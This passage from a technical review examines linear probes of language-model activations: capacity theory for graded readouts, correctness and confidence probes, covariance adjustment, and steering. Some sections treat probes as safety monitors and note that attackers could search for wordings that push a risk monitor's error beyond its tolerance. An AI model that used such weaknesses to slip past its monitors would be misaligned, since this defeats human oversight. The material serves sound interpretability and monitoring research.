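for every point x in every cloud, where y is the correct value for that cloud and ε is the tolerance. A single reading outside the tolerance counts as failure. Capacity is the largest ratio of levels to units, P/N, at which such a reader exists, so a high capacity means that the reader needs few units per level.

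In the simplest case, each cloud is a single point in a random position and the tolerance is zero. Each level then gives one equation in N unknowns, the weights. These equations generally have a solution for up to N levels but no more, so the capacity is 1, even if the values are random. A probe with at least as many dimensions as training prompts can therefore fit almost any labels exactly, so such a fit is not evidence of what the model represents.

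A tolerance above zero turns each equation into a range of acceptable readings, so a reader can handle more levels with the same units. The benefit depends on how large the tolerance is compared with the spread of the values. If the values have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with one another, the rescaled tolerance is

ε / (σ√(1 − ρ)).

The correlation means that the values share a common part. With many levels, the reader needs almost no extra units to reproduce that part, and only the remaining spread affects how many units it needs.

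These results describe random clouds in very large populations. For real data, Slatton and colleagues compress the activations into a smaller number of random mixtures of all the units and check whether a successful reader still exists. The critical dimension is the smallest number of mixtures that gives at least a 50% chance of success, and the capacity is P divided by that number. They also derive a formula that avoids repeating the compression. It uses how close a random set of weights typically lies to a set that works. When many sets of weights work, this distance is smaller and fewer dimensions are enough. On data with 200 dimensions, the formula agreed almost perfectly with the direct method.

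### What a tighter tolerance costs

Suppose a monitor has to score 1,000 kinds of request for risk on a scale from 0 to 100. The different wordings of each kind form a cloud. The risks of the 1,000 kinds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the clouds lie in random positions. Wording moves the activations in 10 directions within each cloud, and the cloud's radius is 30% of the typical distance from the origin to a cloud's centre. The theory then gives these approximate requirements:

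| Tolerance | Dimensions needed if wording has no effect | Dimensions needed with clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 100 | 290 |
| 20 points | 540 | 1,700 |
| 10 points | 850 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 960 | 7,100 |
| 0 points | 1,000 | 11,000 |

A linear reader would need nearly all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B to meet a tolerance of 10 points, and none could meet a tolerance of 5 points, however many examples the developer collected. If wording had no effect, the same tightening would require only 13% more dimensions.

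Clouds reduce a linear reader's capacity because its output must not change much with the variation inside each cloud. At zero tolerance, the weights must give each centre the right value and be at right angles to all 10 directions in which wording moves the activations, which makes 11 conditions per cloud. A tolerance lets the weights tilt slightly towards those directions. Capacity still falls as clouds get wider, because less tilt is allowed, and as they gain dimensions, because each one adds a condition.

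The loosest tolerance is easy to meet because even a reader that assigned every request the average risk would be within 40 points for 95% of the kinds of request.

The cost also depends on how the clouds line up. If R is the radius of the clouds and r is the typical distance of their centres from the origin, the rescaled radius is

R√(1 − γ) / (r√(1 − ψ)).

Here γ is the correlation between the directions in which different clouds spread, and ψ is the correlation between their centres. If politeness moves the activations the same way for every kind of request, the reader can cancel its effect on all of them at once. A γ of 0.75 halves the rescaled radius, reducing the requirement at 5 points from 7,100 dimensions to about 4,000. A ψ of 0.75 doubles the rescaled radius, because a position that all the clouds share doesn't help to tell them apart.

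Because its positions are random, the example probably overstates how many dimensions a reader needs. A model that represents risk would tend to put requests of similar risk near each other, at least along some directions. If the centres lay in order along a straight line, the reader could read all 1,000 from one direction and would need other dimensions only to cancel the effects of wording. The table is therefore a better guide to how quickly the required number of dimensions rises than to how many a real monitor needs.

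### The recordings from monkeys

The recordings come from macaques that looked at pictures of objects on complex backgrounds. Slatton and colleagues measured capacity for the object's size, horizontal position and vertical position. They divided each variable's range into five equal intervals and took the responses to 15 pictures in each interval. The background and the object's other pose variables could differ freely among those pictures, so each set of responses contained plenty of variation unrelated to the variable being measured.

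The researchers compared the raw pixels of the pictures with the activity of neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, and the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage. For all three variables, capacity was lowest in the pixels, higher in V4 and highest in the inferior temporal cortex. They calculated capacity separately for each category of object, such as animals or fruit, and averaged the results. Earlier researchers had found the same order in these recordings by training linear decoders and testing them on new pictures.

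The pixels already specify where the object is, so the increase must come from how later areas arrange that information, which lets a linear reader extract it with fewer dimensions. By analogy, a monitor might read risk more easily from a later layer of a language model than from an earlier one.

Slatton and colleagues argue that capacity has an advantage over a decoder's test error because it translates directly into the number of neurons a reader needs for a given accuracy. That number needs careful interpretation because each random mixture draws on every recorded neuron, so ten mixtures can contain information that ten individual neurons would miss. Tiberi and Sompolinsky, in *Manifold geometry underlies a unified code for category and category-independent features*, study how recording only some of the units affects estimates of how well a linear reader can recover variables such as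 position and size. Their theory groups responses into one cloud per object category, so position varies within each cloud instead of between clouds. For a monitor, the equivalent would be one cloud per topic, with risk varying inside it.

The number of pictures also limits the result. The five intervals hold 15 pictures each, and a reader with 75 weights can generally fit all 75 pictures exactly, whatever their labels. The critical dimension therefore can't exceed 75, even for neurons that carry no information about the object's size. Using the same number of pictures for each area makes the comparison between areas fair, but a reader that had to handle thousands of new pictures would probably need more dimensions. The intervals are also coarse. If each interval is labeled with its midpoint, a picture's true value can differ from its label by up to a tenth of the whole range, in addition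 to the reader's own error.

### The largest error and the average error

Fisher information and capacity measure different kinds of precision. Fisher information is local and concerns the average squared error. Capacity covers the whole range with one set of weights, and it depends only on the outermost points of each cloud, because weights that read those points within the tolerance also read everything between them within it. Adding a thousand typical prompts to the middle of a cloud would therefore not change the capacity, but adding one strange prompt far outside it could lower the capacity considerably.

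The two measures can disagree because of the noise or the shape of the code. Fisher information is infinite on the noise-free half circle used to illustrate character counts, yet the least-squares probe was off by up to 14 characters. Choosing the weights to minimise the largest error would reduce it to 9 characters but raise the typical error from 5.2 to 6.3. No linear reader of the half circle can keep its error within 8 characters for every count.

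When the errors are random, the largest one also tends to grow with the number of prompts the monitor reads. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest error is typically about 13 points among 75 prompts, 17 among 1,000 and 25 among a million. Keeping the largest error in a million prompts to about 10 points would require a standard deviation of 2, and so about six times as much Fisher information.

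A limit on the largest error suits a monitor that must not miss a severe attack, especially if attackers can search for the wording that produces the largest error. But the measured capacity covers only the wordings in the data, so an attacker may find one outside every cloud. The measured capacity is also sensitive to labeling mistakes. If a reviewer rates a harmless request at 60 instead of 10, a reader with a tolerance of 10 points has to fit that mistake too, which may take extra dimensions. Fisher information would change much less, because one wrong label among thousands barely affects the averages and covariances.

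### From yes-or-no labels to graded ones

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of regression capacity in a language model. Slatton and colleagues mention that researchers could in future use it to follow a continuous variable through a neural network's layers or over the course of training.

Researchers have, however, applied the older version of the theory, which deals with categories, to language models. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) traces this version to work by Cover in 1965 and Gardner in 1988 on how many single points a linear boundary can classify, which later researchers extended to clouds of points. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses random projections to find how many dimensions a linear boundary needs to separate one category from the rest. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model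 as it reasons through problems made of smaller yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person meets one condition for eligibility. At chosen points in the reasoning, the researchers group the activations by the correct answer to one of those questions and calculate how easily a linear boundary separates the groups.

Classification is easier than reading a graded value, because a point only has to fall on the correct side of the boundary, at any distance from it. For single points in random positions, the capacity for yes-or-no labels is 2, twice the capacity for exact values. A monitor that only raises an alarm above a fixed threshold could use classification, but one that ranks requests for human reviewers or sends middling scores to a second model needs graded values.

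To measure the critical dimension for risk, a researcher would need prompts at several levels of risk, with topic, length and style varying freely within each level. With only a few hundred prompts, a linear reader that used every dimension could fit almost any labels, but the researcher could still compare the critical dimension for the real labels with that for labels shuffled among the prompts. If the two were similar, the activations would be no better organised for reading risk than for reading arbitrary numbers.

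## Factual-correctness probes: the cost of learning the noise

Adjusting a probe for correlations helps only if the developer can estimate the noise covariance Σ well enough. Probes for factual correctness are a good test of this, because several research groups have fitted them both with and without Σ to the same activations.

Correctness is a yes-or-no property, so the slope f′ becomes Δμ, the gap between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. The difference-of-means readout uses Δμ itself as its weights. The covariance-adjusted readout, which statisticians call linear discriminant analysis, uses

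w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

The squared d′ again takes the place of linear Fisher information. The two readouts point the same way when Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, so that multiplying Δμ by Σ only changes its length. This is true when every unit has the same variance and no two units share noise, and it remains true if we add differential correlations, because they lie along Δμ.

The readouts differ a good deal on real activations. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares them on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three public datasets of factual and made-up answers. The table gives the average AUC and the squared d′ it implies if the scores follow bell curves.

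| Readout | AUC | Squared d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 | 1.9 |
| Covariance-adjusted, with shrinkage | 0.920 | 3.9 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 | 5.5 |

Shrinkage pulls the measured covariance towards a simpler matrix. Penalizing large weights in logistic regression has a similar effect, turning the weights towards the mean difference as the penalty grows. Ignoring correlations loses about two thirds of the information that a linear reader can get from these activations.

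Lee and colleagues attribute 73% of the gap between the top and bottom rows to the difficulty of estimating the covariance. But the difference-of-means readout doesn't estimate a covariance, so the 73% is better understood as the gain from the adjustment. Another of their results shows the estimation difficulty more directly. When they rescaled the activations to give every direction the same measured variance, the same logistic regression fell to 0.790, below the difference of means.

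They also found that deleting the mean-difference direction from the activations reduced detection to chance, and they take this as evidence that the signal is a shift in the mean. This is weak evidence, because deleting that direction makes the two class averages equal, which leaves a linear probe nothing to separate. The same would happen with any property that a linear probe can read.

### Millions of entries to estimate

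Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used far more data. They asked Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B 20,000 questions from TriviaQA and sampled 32 answers to each. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to detect whether that word correctly described the answer. Each answer appeared equally often with both words, so a probe couldn't succeed using only features of the answer, such as its length. This gave 643,188 training examples for Gemma and about 1.22 million for each of the others.

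Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 dimensions, so its Σ has d(d + 1)/2, or about 4.7 million, separate entries. Bhandari and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case where the true covariance is the identity matrix, so the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of the covariance measured from n examples still spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

| Examples, for d = 3,072 | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Ratio |
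|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 0.37 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 1.22 million | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

Inverting the matrix turns a small variance into a large weight. With 10,000 examples, the readout multiplies the gap by 5 in the direction with the smallest estimated variance and by about 0.4 in the direction with the largest, although the true variance is the same in every direction.

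Errors in the class averages add to the damage. Let s be the d′ of the best linear reader, and suppose half the examples belong to each class. If the noise follows a bell curve and both n and d are large, a readout fitted without shrinkage has a squared d′ of about

s² × (1 − d/n) × s²/(s² + 4d/n).

The factor 1 − d/n comes from errors in the covariance. The last factor comes from small random errors in the measured gap, one in each of the d directions. Multiplying by the inverse covariance makes these errors count equally, so together they outweigh a weak signal.

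The signal for Llama is weak. With all the data, its covariance-adjusted readout had an AUC of 0.656 on validation questions, so s² is about 0.32. Cutting the training set to 20,000 examples should then lose 15% of the information through errors in the estimated covariance, and about two thirds of the rest through errors in the estimated averages. At that size, the formula predicts an AUC of 0.59 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen, and Bhandari and colleagues measured 0.59 and 0.65. The readouts trained on 20,000 examples still beat the difference of means on the same questions, even though the difference of means used the full training set.

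Bhandari and colleagues also tried shrinkage. They replaced the measured correlation matrix R with

(1 − α)R + αI,

where α = 0 keeps the measured correlations and α = 1 ignores them. With hundreds of examples per dimension, shrinkage made almost no difference. A standard formula that sets α from the estimated sampling error chose values below 0.0001, and tuning α by trial changed the test AUC by at most 0.01. Ignoring the correlations completely was costly, reducing the validation AUC from between 0.61 and 0.77 to between 0.52 and 0.65.

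Lee and colleagues needed shrinkage because they had so few examples per dimension. For one of their datasets, each training set had about 4,700 examples for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. If the true covariance were the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1, the eigenvalues measured from that many examples would range from 0.004 to 3.7. Another dataset had fewer training examples than dimensions, so the measured covariance had no inverse.

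### Whether nonlinear probes read more

Lee and colleagues argue that a nonlinear probe can look better than a linear one merely because the linear one has a poor covariance estimate. Bhandari and colleagues found partial support for this. Fitting the covariance-adjusted readout to all the data instead of 20,000 examples closed 41% of its gap to a small neural network for Llama and 25% for Qwen. But the neural network's AUC on new trivia questions was still 0.05 to 0.10 higher, and covariance error can't explain that difference with so much data.

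The way the data was labelled might explain this result. Suppose that a correct answer moves the activations by u, that the word "True" moves them by v, and that the two effects simply add. The word is right when a correct answer is paired with "True" or a wrong answer with "False", and the activations in these two cases average (u + v)/2. The cases where the word is wrong have the same average, so Δμ is zero and no linear probe can beat chance. A neural network could read correctness and the word separately, then check whether they match.

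A linear probe can therefore succeed on this task only to the extent that the model has already compared the word with the answer. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked whether their neural network probe makes the comparison itself. Until someone checks, its lead over the linear probe doesn't show that models store correctness in a nonlinear form.

When Lee and colleagues labelled each text directly as factual or made up, a neural network scored within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression in every test. Theory predicts such a tie if both classes have the same Gaussian noise, because the best possible probe is then linear. None of the more elaborate probes they tried did better, and a neural network built to an earlier published design did worse, at 0.919 against 0.952.

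Nonlinear probes gain less from curvature than one might expect. Hai and Li simulated classes on a sphere with noise in all directions. Neural networks and kernel methods, which can draw curved boundaries, recovered almost none of the performance that a linear probe lost because of the curvature. Even a method given the true sphere did no better.

### New datasets

Without retraining their trivia probes, Bhandari and colleagues tested them on questions from HaluEval, a benchmark for made-up answers, and PopQA, a dataset about obscure people and things.

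| Model | Probe | TriviaQA (validation) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 0.66 | 0.62 | no clear signal |
| | Covariance-adjusted | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| | Neural network | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | Covariance-adjusted | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | Neural network | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Difference of means | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
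| | Covariance-adjusted | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Adjusting for correlations also helps on new questions for Gemma and Llama, but not for Qwen. Qwen's difference of means was barely better than chance on trivia, yet it beat the covariance-adjusted readout on both new datasets and the neural network on PopQA. This may be because the noise correlations changed between datasets. The PopQA labels are also unreliable, because about 16% of Qwen's responses asked which person or thing the question meant, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong.

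The gap Δμ can change as well as the noise, and better covariance estimates can't fix a probe whose signal direction is wrong. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into two halves with different topics. The mean-difference directions from the two halves had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.12 between different datasets. When they applied a direction learned from ready-made answers to answers that Qwen had written itself, the AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing.

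A milder shift occurred in medicine. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained correctness probes on 400 exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Testing the probes on new medical specialties lowered their AUC by about 0.03, and rewriting the questions as clinical notes or informal messages lowered it by about 0.10. Using questions from two other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21.

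A developer can avoid estimating millions of covariances by keeping only the directions in which activations are largest, but the resulting loss in performance may not show up in tests on familiar data. Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's 2,304 dimensions to 64 and retrained the neural-network probe. It kept 85% of its above-chance AUC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 dimensions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on PopQA.

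### Stable directions

The difference of means is less sensitive to the choice of examples than logistic regression is. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured this for sentiment, using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The researchers divided the topics into halves, used each method to fit a direction to each half, and compared the directions from the two halves. For English messages in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, the cosine similarity was 0.858 (an angle of 31 degrees) for the difference of means and 0.516 (59 degrees) for the logistic-regression weights.

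The mean difference was more stable in all 23 combinations of model, language and method of reading the tokens. Said and colleagues had chosen the layers where mean differences agreed best, which favours that result. Each half also contained only about 30 pairs of messages, far too few to learn correlations among thousands of units.

A probe's scores can be stable even when its weights are not. The scores change little when the weights shift in directions where the activations hardly vary, but cosine similarity treats all directions alike. Covariance adjustment puts large weights on these low-variance directions, so two probes can have low cosine similarity and still rank most texts similarly.

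A stable direction can also measure the wrong thing. In one model's second layer, the sentiment directions from separate halves of the Yoruba data had a similarity of 0.943, but they were almost identical to the direction for sentence length. Said and colleagues excluded this layer because they required a layer's sentiment direction to be nearly perpendicular to its length direction.

### Reading a concept and changing it

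Researchers often test whether a model uses a concept by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and observing how the output changes. The direction that reads a concept best may be a poor one for steering. In the earlier two-unit example, the quantity moves the activations along (2, 1), but at a noise correlation of 0.8 the best weights for reading it are (2, −1). Adding (2, −1) would lower the second unit, whereas a real increase in the quantity raises it. Multiplying the weights by Σ recovers the direction (2, 1).

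*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. If a concept moves activations in a fixed direction and other factors are controlled, the mean difference estimates that direction, while a probe may find a different direction that detects the concept better.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters:

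w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

With a small λ, the probe direction fully accounts for the correlations, and as λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment, the probes were most accurate when λ was close to the average noise variance per dimension, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Using the mean difference itself lowered the AUCs to between 0.60 and 0.89.

Steering worked best when λ was roughly 10 to 300 times the average noise variance, which gives directions much closer to the mean difference. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker scaled each push so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average noise variance had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60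 combinations of layer, model and concept.

The size of the difference is less certain. In the main experiment, which used different texts for probing and steering, the best probes steered sentiment about as well as the mean difference did. With the same texts for both, directions near the best probe had clearly less effect on sentiment than the mean difference. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, using the same texts weakened the mean difference so much that a direction near the best probe steered better.

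A model may still use a concept even if adding the probe's weights to its activations has little effect. But how well a direction reads a concept is related to how well it steers the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that the difference between two classes' mean activations steered more reliably when it separated the classes well.

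### When to ignore the correlations

The number of examples per dimension matters most. Applied to the results of Lee and colleagues, the formula for fitted readouts predicts that covariance adjustment without shrinkage would need about two examples per dimension, or some 7,700 for Llama-3.1-8B, to match the difference of means.

Shrinkage or a strong penalty greatly reduces that requirement. On TruthfulQA, with about 3,300 training examples, the penalised logistic regression beat the difference of means by about 0.12 in AUC for all three models. The advantage disappears only with very small training sets. In the medical study, with 800 training examples, the difference of means matched penalised logistic regression. Lee and colleagues found that a probe restricted to three directions, the first being the mean difference, beat a logistic regression that used all dimensions when there were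 200 examples or fewer, but lost to it when there were 500 or more.

Small samples also inflate a probe's apparent accuracy, as they do with neurons. When Hai and Li simulated 300 examples with 768 dimensions and no difference between the classes, the apparent d′ was 3.24. Measuring the gap separately on two halves of the data reduced the apparent d′ to 0.50.

A difference-of-means readout is therefore the better choice for a probe built from a few dozen prompts, such as the evaluation-awareness probe with its 16 pairs. It is also the safer starting point for steering, and is worth testing as a fallback when the traffic will differ from the training data in ways the developer can't sample. A developer with thousands of labelled examples from the traffic the monitor will read should adjust for the correlations and use held-out examples to choose the amount of shrinkage.

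## Confidence: what probes recover and how exactly

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three quantities. One is the chance that the model's answer is right. Another is the probability the model's output layer gives to the answer the model chooses. A third is the number or phrase the model produces when someone asks how sure it is. A model can give its answers a probability of 0.9, state a confidence of 60%, and be right half the time.

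*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measures all three in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma answered four-option factual questions and got 55% right. The researchers calibrated the probability of each chosen option by temperature scaling, which divides the output scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In a separate pass, they showed Gemma its own answer and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

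The probes used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, to read the activations at the last token before the answer. Up to layer 40, the best R² was 0.58 for the option probability and 0.39 for the stated confidence, so typical errors were 65% and 78% of the standard deviation. If the option probability had a standard deviation of 15 points, the probe would typically be about 10 points off. The best AUC for correctness was only 0.59.

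The option probability is the easiest of the three to read because the model computes it from these activations. Later layers complete the calculation, and R² rises to 0.74 at the last one. It stays below 1, probably because converting scores to probabilities involves exponentials, which a linear probe can only approximate. The stated confidence comes from a second pass in which the model also reads its answer, so activations from before the answer can hold only part of what determines it. Correctness depends on facts outside the model, so if Gemma has learned a wrong date, its activations may contain no sign of the mistake.

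A low AUC for correctness doesn't have to mean that the probe is bad. Suppose a reader knew the exact chance that each answer was right. It still couldn't predict every outcome, because an answer with a 60% chance is wrong 40% of the time. Its AUC would be

AUC = 1/2 + G / (4m(1 − m)),

where m is the share of right answers and G is the average difference between the chances of two randomly chosen answers. With chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, this gives 0.83. With chances spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, it gives only 0.63. Gemma may be close to the second case. The high- and low-confidence trials that the researchers selected for a later experiment had average probabilities of 0.64 and 0.29.

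One figure doesn't fit this explanation. The option probability had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63 for correctness on the test questions, but 0.81 on the separate questions used to choose the scaling constant. With 1,000 questions in a set, the sampling error is about 0.02, so something else must differ between the two sets.

### What the model acts on

The same experiment tested whether Gemma uses its confidence. The researchers asked the questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer, which Gemma chose 27% of the time. The option probability from the first round, when Gemma could not decline, predicted these choices. A rise of 10 points cut the odds of declining by 43%.

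In all four models tested, stated confidence further improved predictions of when the model would decline, even though in Gemma it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.53). A probe trained on correctness added nothing. After the researchers removed what the two confidence measures could explain, the probe's score predicted declining with an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma therefore seems to decline based on its own estimate of its chances of being right, even when that estimate is wrong.

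To get causal evidence, the researchers averaged the activations from 25 high-confidence trials and from 25 low-confidence trials, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. Steering Gemma towards low confidence raised the rate of declining to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as it attempted questions it would otherwise have declined.

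The interpretation is less certain than the size of the effect. The researchers chose the trials by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of declining, so the direction may represent a tendency to decline as well as confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from declining to the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable response, so that shift is almost the same as declining less often. The comparison with first-round confidence is less ambiguous, but it is only a correlation.

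The activations also contained information about declining that neither confidence measure captured. With both measures held fixed, the activations still predicted declining with an AUC of 0.77, even though the researchers had recorded them before they added the fifth option. A developer who wants to predict when a model will decline should therefore train a probe on declining itself rather than use a confidence probe.

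### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a reader's probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The tester sorts predictions into bins by their probability, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in bin b − average probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin and N is the total. It measures calibration only, not precision.

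The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It covers both properties, because it equals

C + m(1 − m) − V.

C is the average squared gap between a score and the success rate among cases with that score. V is the variance of those success rates, so it grows as the reader better separates likely successes from likely failures. A reader that always gives the overall success rate m gets m(1 − m), so m(1 − m) is a useful baseline.

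Gemma's stated confidence shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.241. The researchers replaced each confidence phrase with a success rate estimated from other questions, preserving the phrases' ranking, and the ECE fell to 0.018. The AUC stayed at 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so the new probabilities were well calibrated but barely separated the questions Gemma answered correctly from those it got wrong.

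*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* finds a similar separation between ranking and calibration. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, predicts news events from retrieved articles and is correct about 37% of the time. The researchers tried three ways of combining activations across tokens. Mean pooling averages them. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, using weights the probe learns. Covariance pooling records which learned combinations of activations rise and fall together across the text.

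Attention and covariance probes ranked forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident. Both kinds read the same activations, so the overconfidence must come from the attention probes and their training. The researchers chose a covariance probe, which had about half the expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence and the same AUC, 0.76.

On two general-purpose models, the probes ranked answers better than the models' stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.67 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.78 against 0.69 for GLM-4.5-Air. But some of the reasoning that the probes read already contained a draft answer or a stated probability. Without those cases, the advantage was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the confidence interval included zero. Calibration improved greatly for both models, with the ECE falling from 0.287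 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102 on the full test sets.

### When the ranking transfers and the scale does not

A deployed probe will meet questions unlike those in its training data. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on other data without refitting. The probe read the activations after a model finished reasoning and before it answered. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, with ten sampled answers per question. The last column compares right and wrong answers only within the same question.

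| Test set | Answers correct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUC, probe | AUC, probe, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.743 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.864 | – |

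The most impressive result is on EntityQuestions, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 73% to 27% and the probe's scores fell with it, so the probe had not simply learned TriviaQA's success rate. The SimpleQA-Verified result is less impressive because only 7% of answers there were right, so a probe that always output zero would also have an ECE of about 0.07.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were far too low. Taken at face value, they had a Brier score of 0.236, much worse than the 0.053 from giving every answer the same probability of 0.94.

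This could happen if mathematical text moves all the activations by the same vector. The probe's score w·x + b would then change by the same amount for every answer, which would keep the answers in the same order but make every probability wrong. A logistic probe's score is in log-odds, so a drop of 2.6 would turn a probability of 0.94 into 0.54. Xi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the slope relating the score to the true log-odds may have changed too.

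If a shift is the main problem, the developer could correct it by adjusting b to match the success rate in the new domain. A hundred labelled answers from that domain would be enough to estimate a success rate of 94% to within about 2 points. Fixing a poor ranking would require new weights and far more labels.

Stated confidence can also be recalibrated, but the correction may not carry over to new questions. Xi and colleagues fitted a correction on TriviaQA, where it lowered the ECE to 0.013. On the other three sets of factual questions, the corrected confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe.

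*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* includes another test in mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason well and state calibrated confidence. A probe fitted on one collection of problems and tested on harder competition problems had the best AUC, 0.929 against 0.865 for the next best measure. Its ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.125 of the recalibrated stated confidence. The paper's forecasting probe also lost some calibration on news sources it hadn't seen, with an ECE of 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, though the stated confidence did worse at 0.178.

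### Hard questions or wrong answers

A probe can have a high AUC without detecting anything about a particular answer. On TriviaQA, Qwen gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to only 266 of the 1,000 questions and was always right or always wrong on the rest. A predictor that used only each question's success rate would have an AUC of about 0.98 if the rates for the mixed questions were spread evenly.

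Comparing answers to the same question removes this advantage, and the probe's AUC on TriviaQA falls from 0.948 to 0.743. If the scores are normally distributed, squared d′ falls from about 5.3 to 0.85, a sixfold loss of information. The comparison is harder partly because it includes only questions the model answers inconsistently. Even so, across the four factual sets, the probe's AUC within a question was 0.65, hardly better than the 0.64 from counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

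*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controlled for difficulty more directly. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, on deciding whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. Kirin had previously cut each text at the final-answer line, but an audit found that 56% of the texts already stated the correct conclusion before that line. The new probe therefore read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only where no answer had yet appeared.

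This probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had produced. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin combined token probabilities with simple facts about each question, and this baseline predicted correctness as well as the activations did. Adding the activations to this baseline raised the AUC by about 0.05, but the interval for that gain included zero.

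Difficulty wasn't the whole explanation, because the probe also distinguished between right and wrong answers to the same question, scoring the right one higher in 74% of pairs. The test used 73 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 84%. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of the signal was visible in the text. The same paired test gave no clear result on school mathematics problems or on a related model.

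Features of the text also explain much of a probe's success on longer reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on Qwen3 models working through hard mathematics problems. The probes reached an AUC of 0.81, while a classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the reasoning included self-checks or backtracking, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probes' advantage fell short of the 0.05 that the researchers had decided beforehand to require as evidence that the activations held additional information.

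In forecasting, probes that read Eternis-Forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted whether its forecast would be right with an AUC of about 0.76. They can't distinguish between forecasts for the same question, since those all share the same prompt. They may be detecting whether the retrieved articles mention the right answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles did and 26% to 33% when they didn't. But if about a tenth of prompts contain the answer, which fits the model's overall accuracy, knowing which prompts do would give an AUC of only about 0.62. The probes must also pick up other differences between questions.

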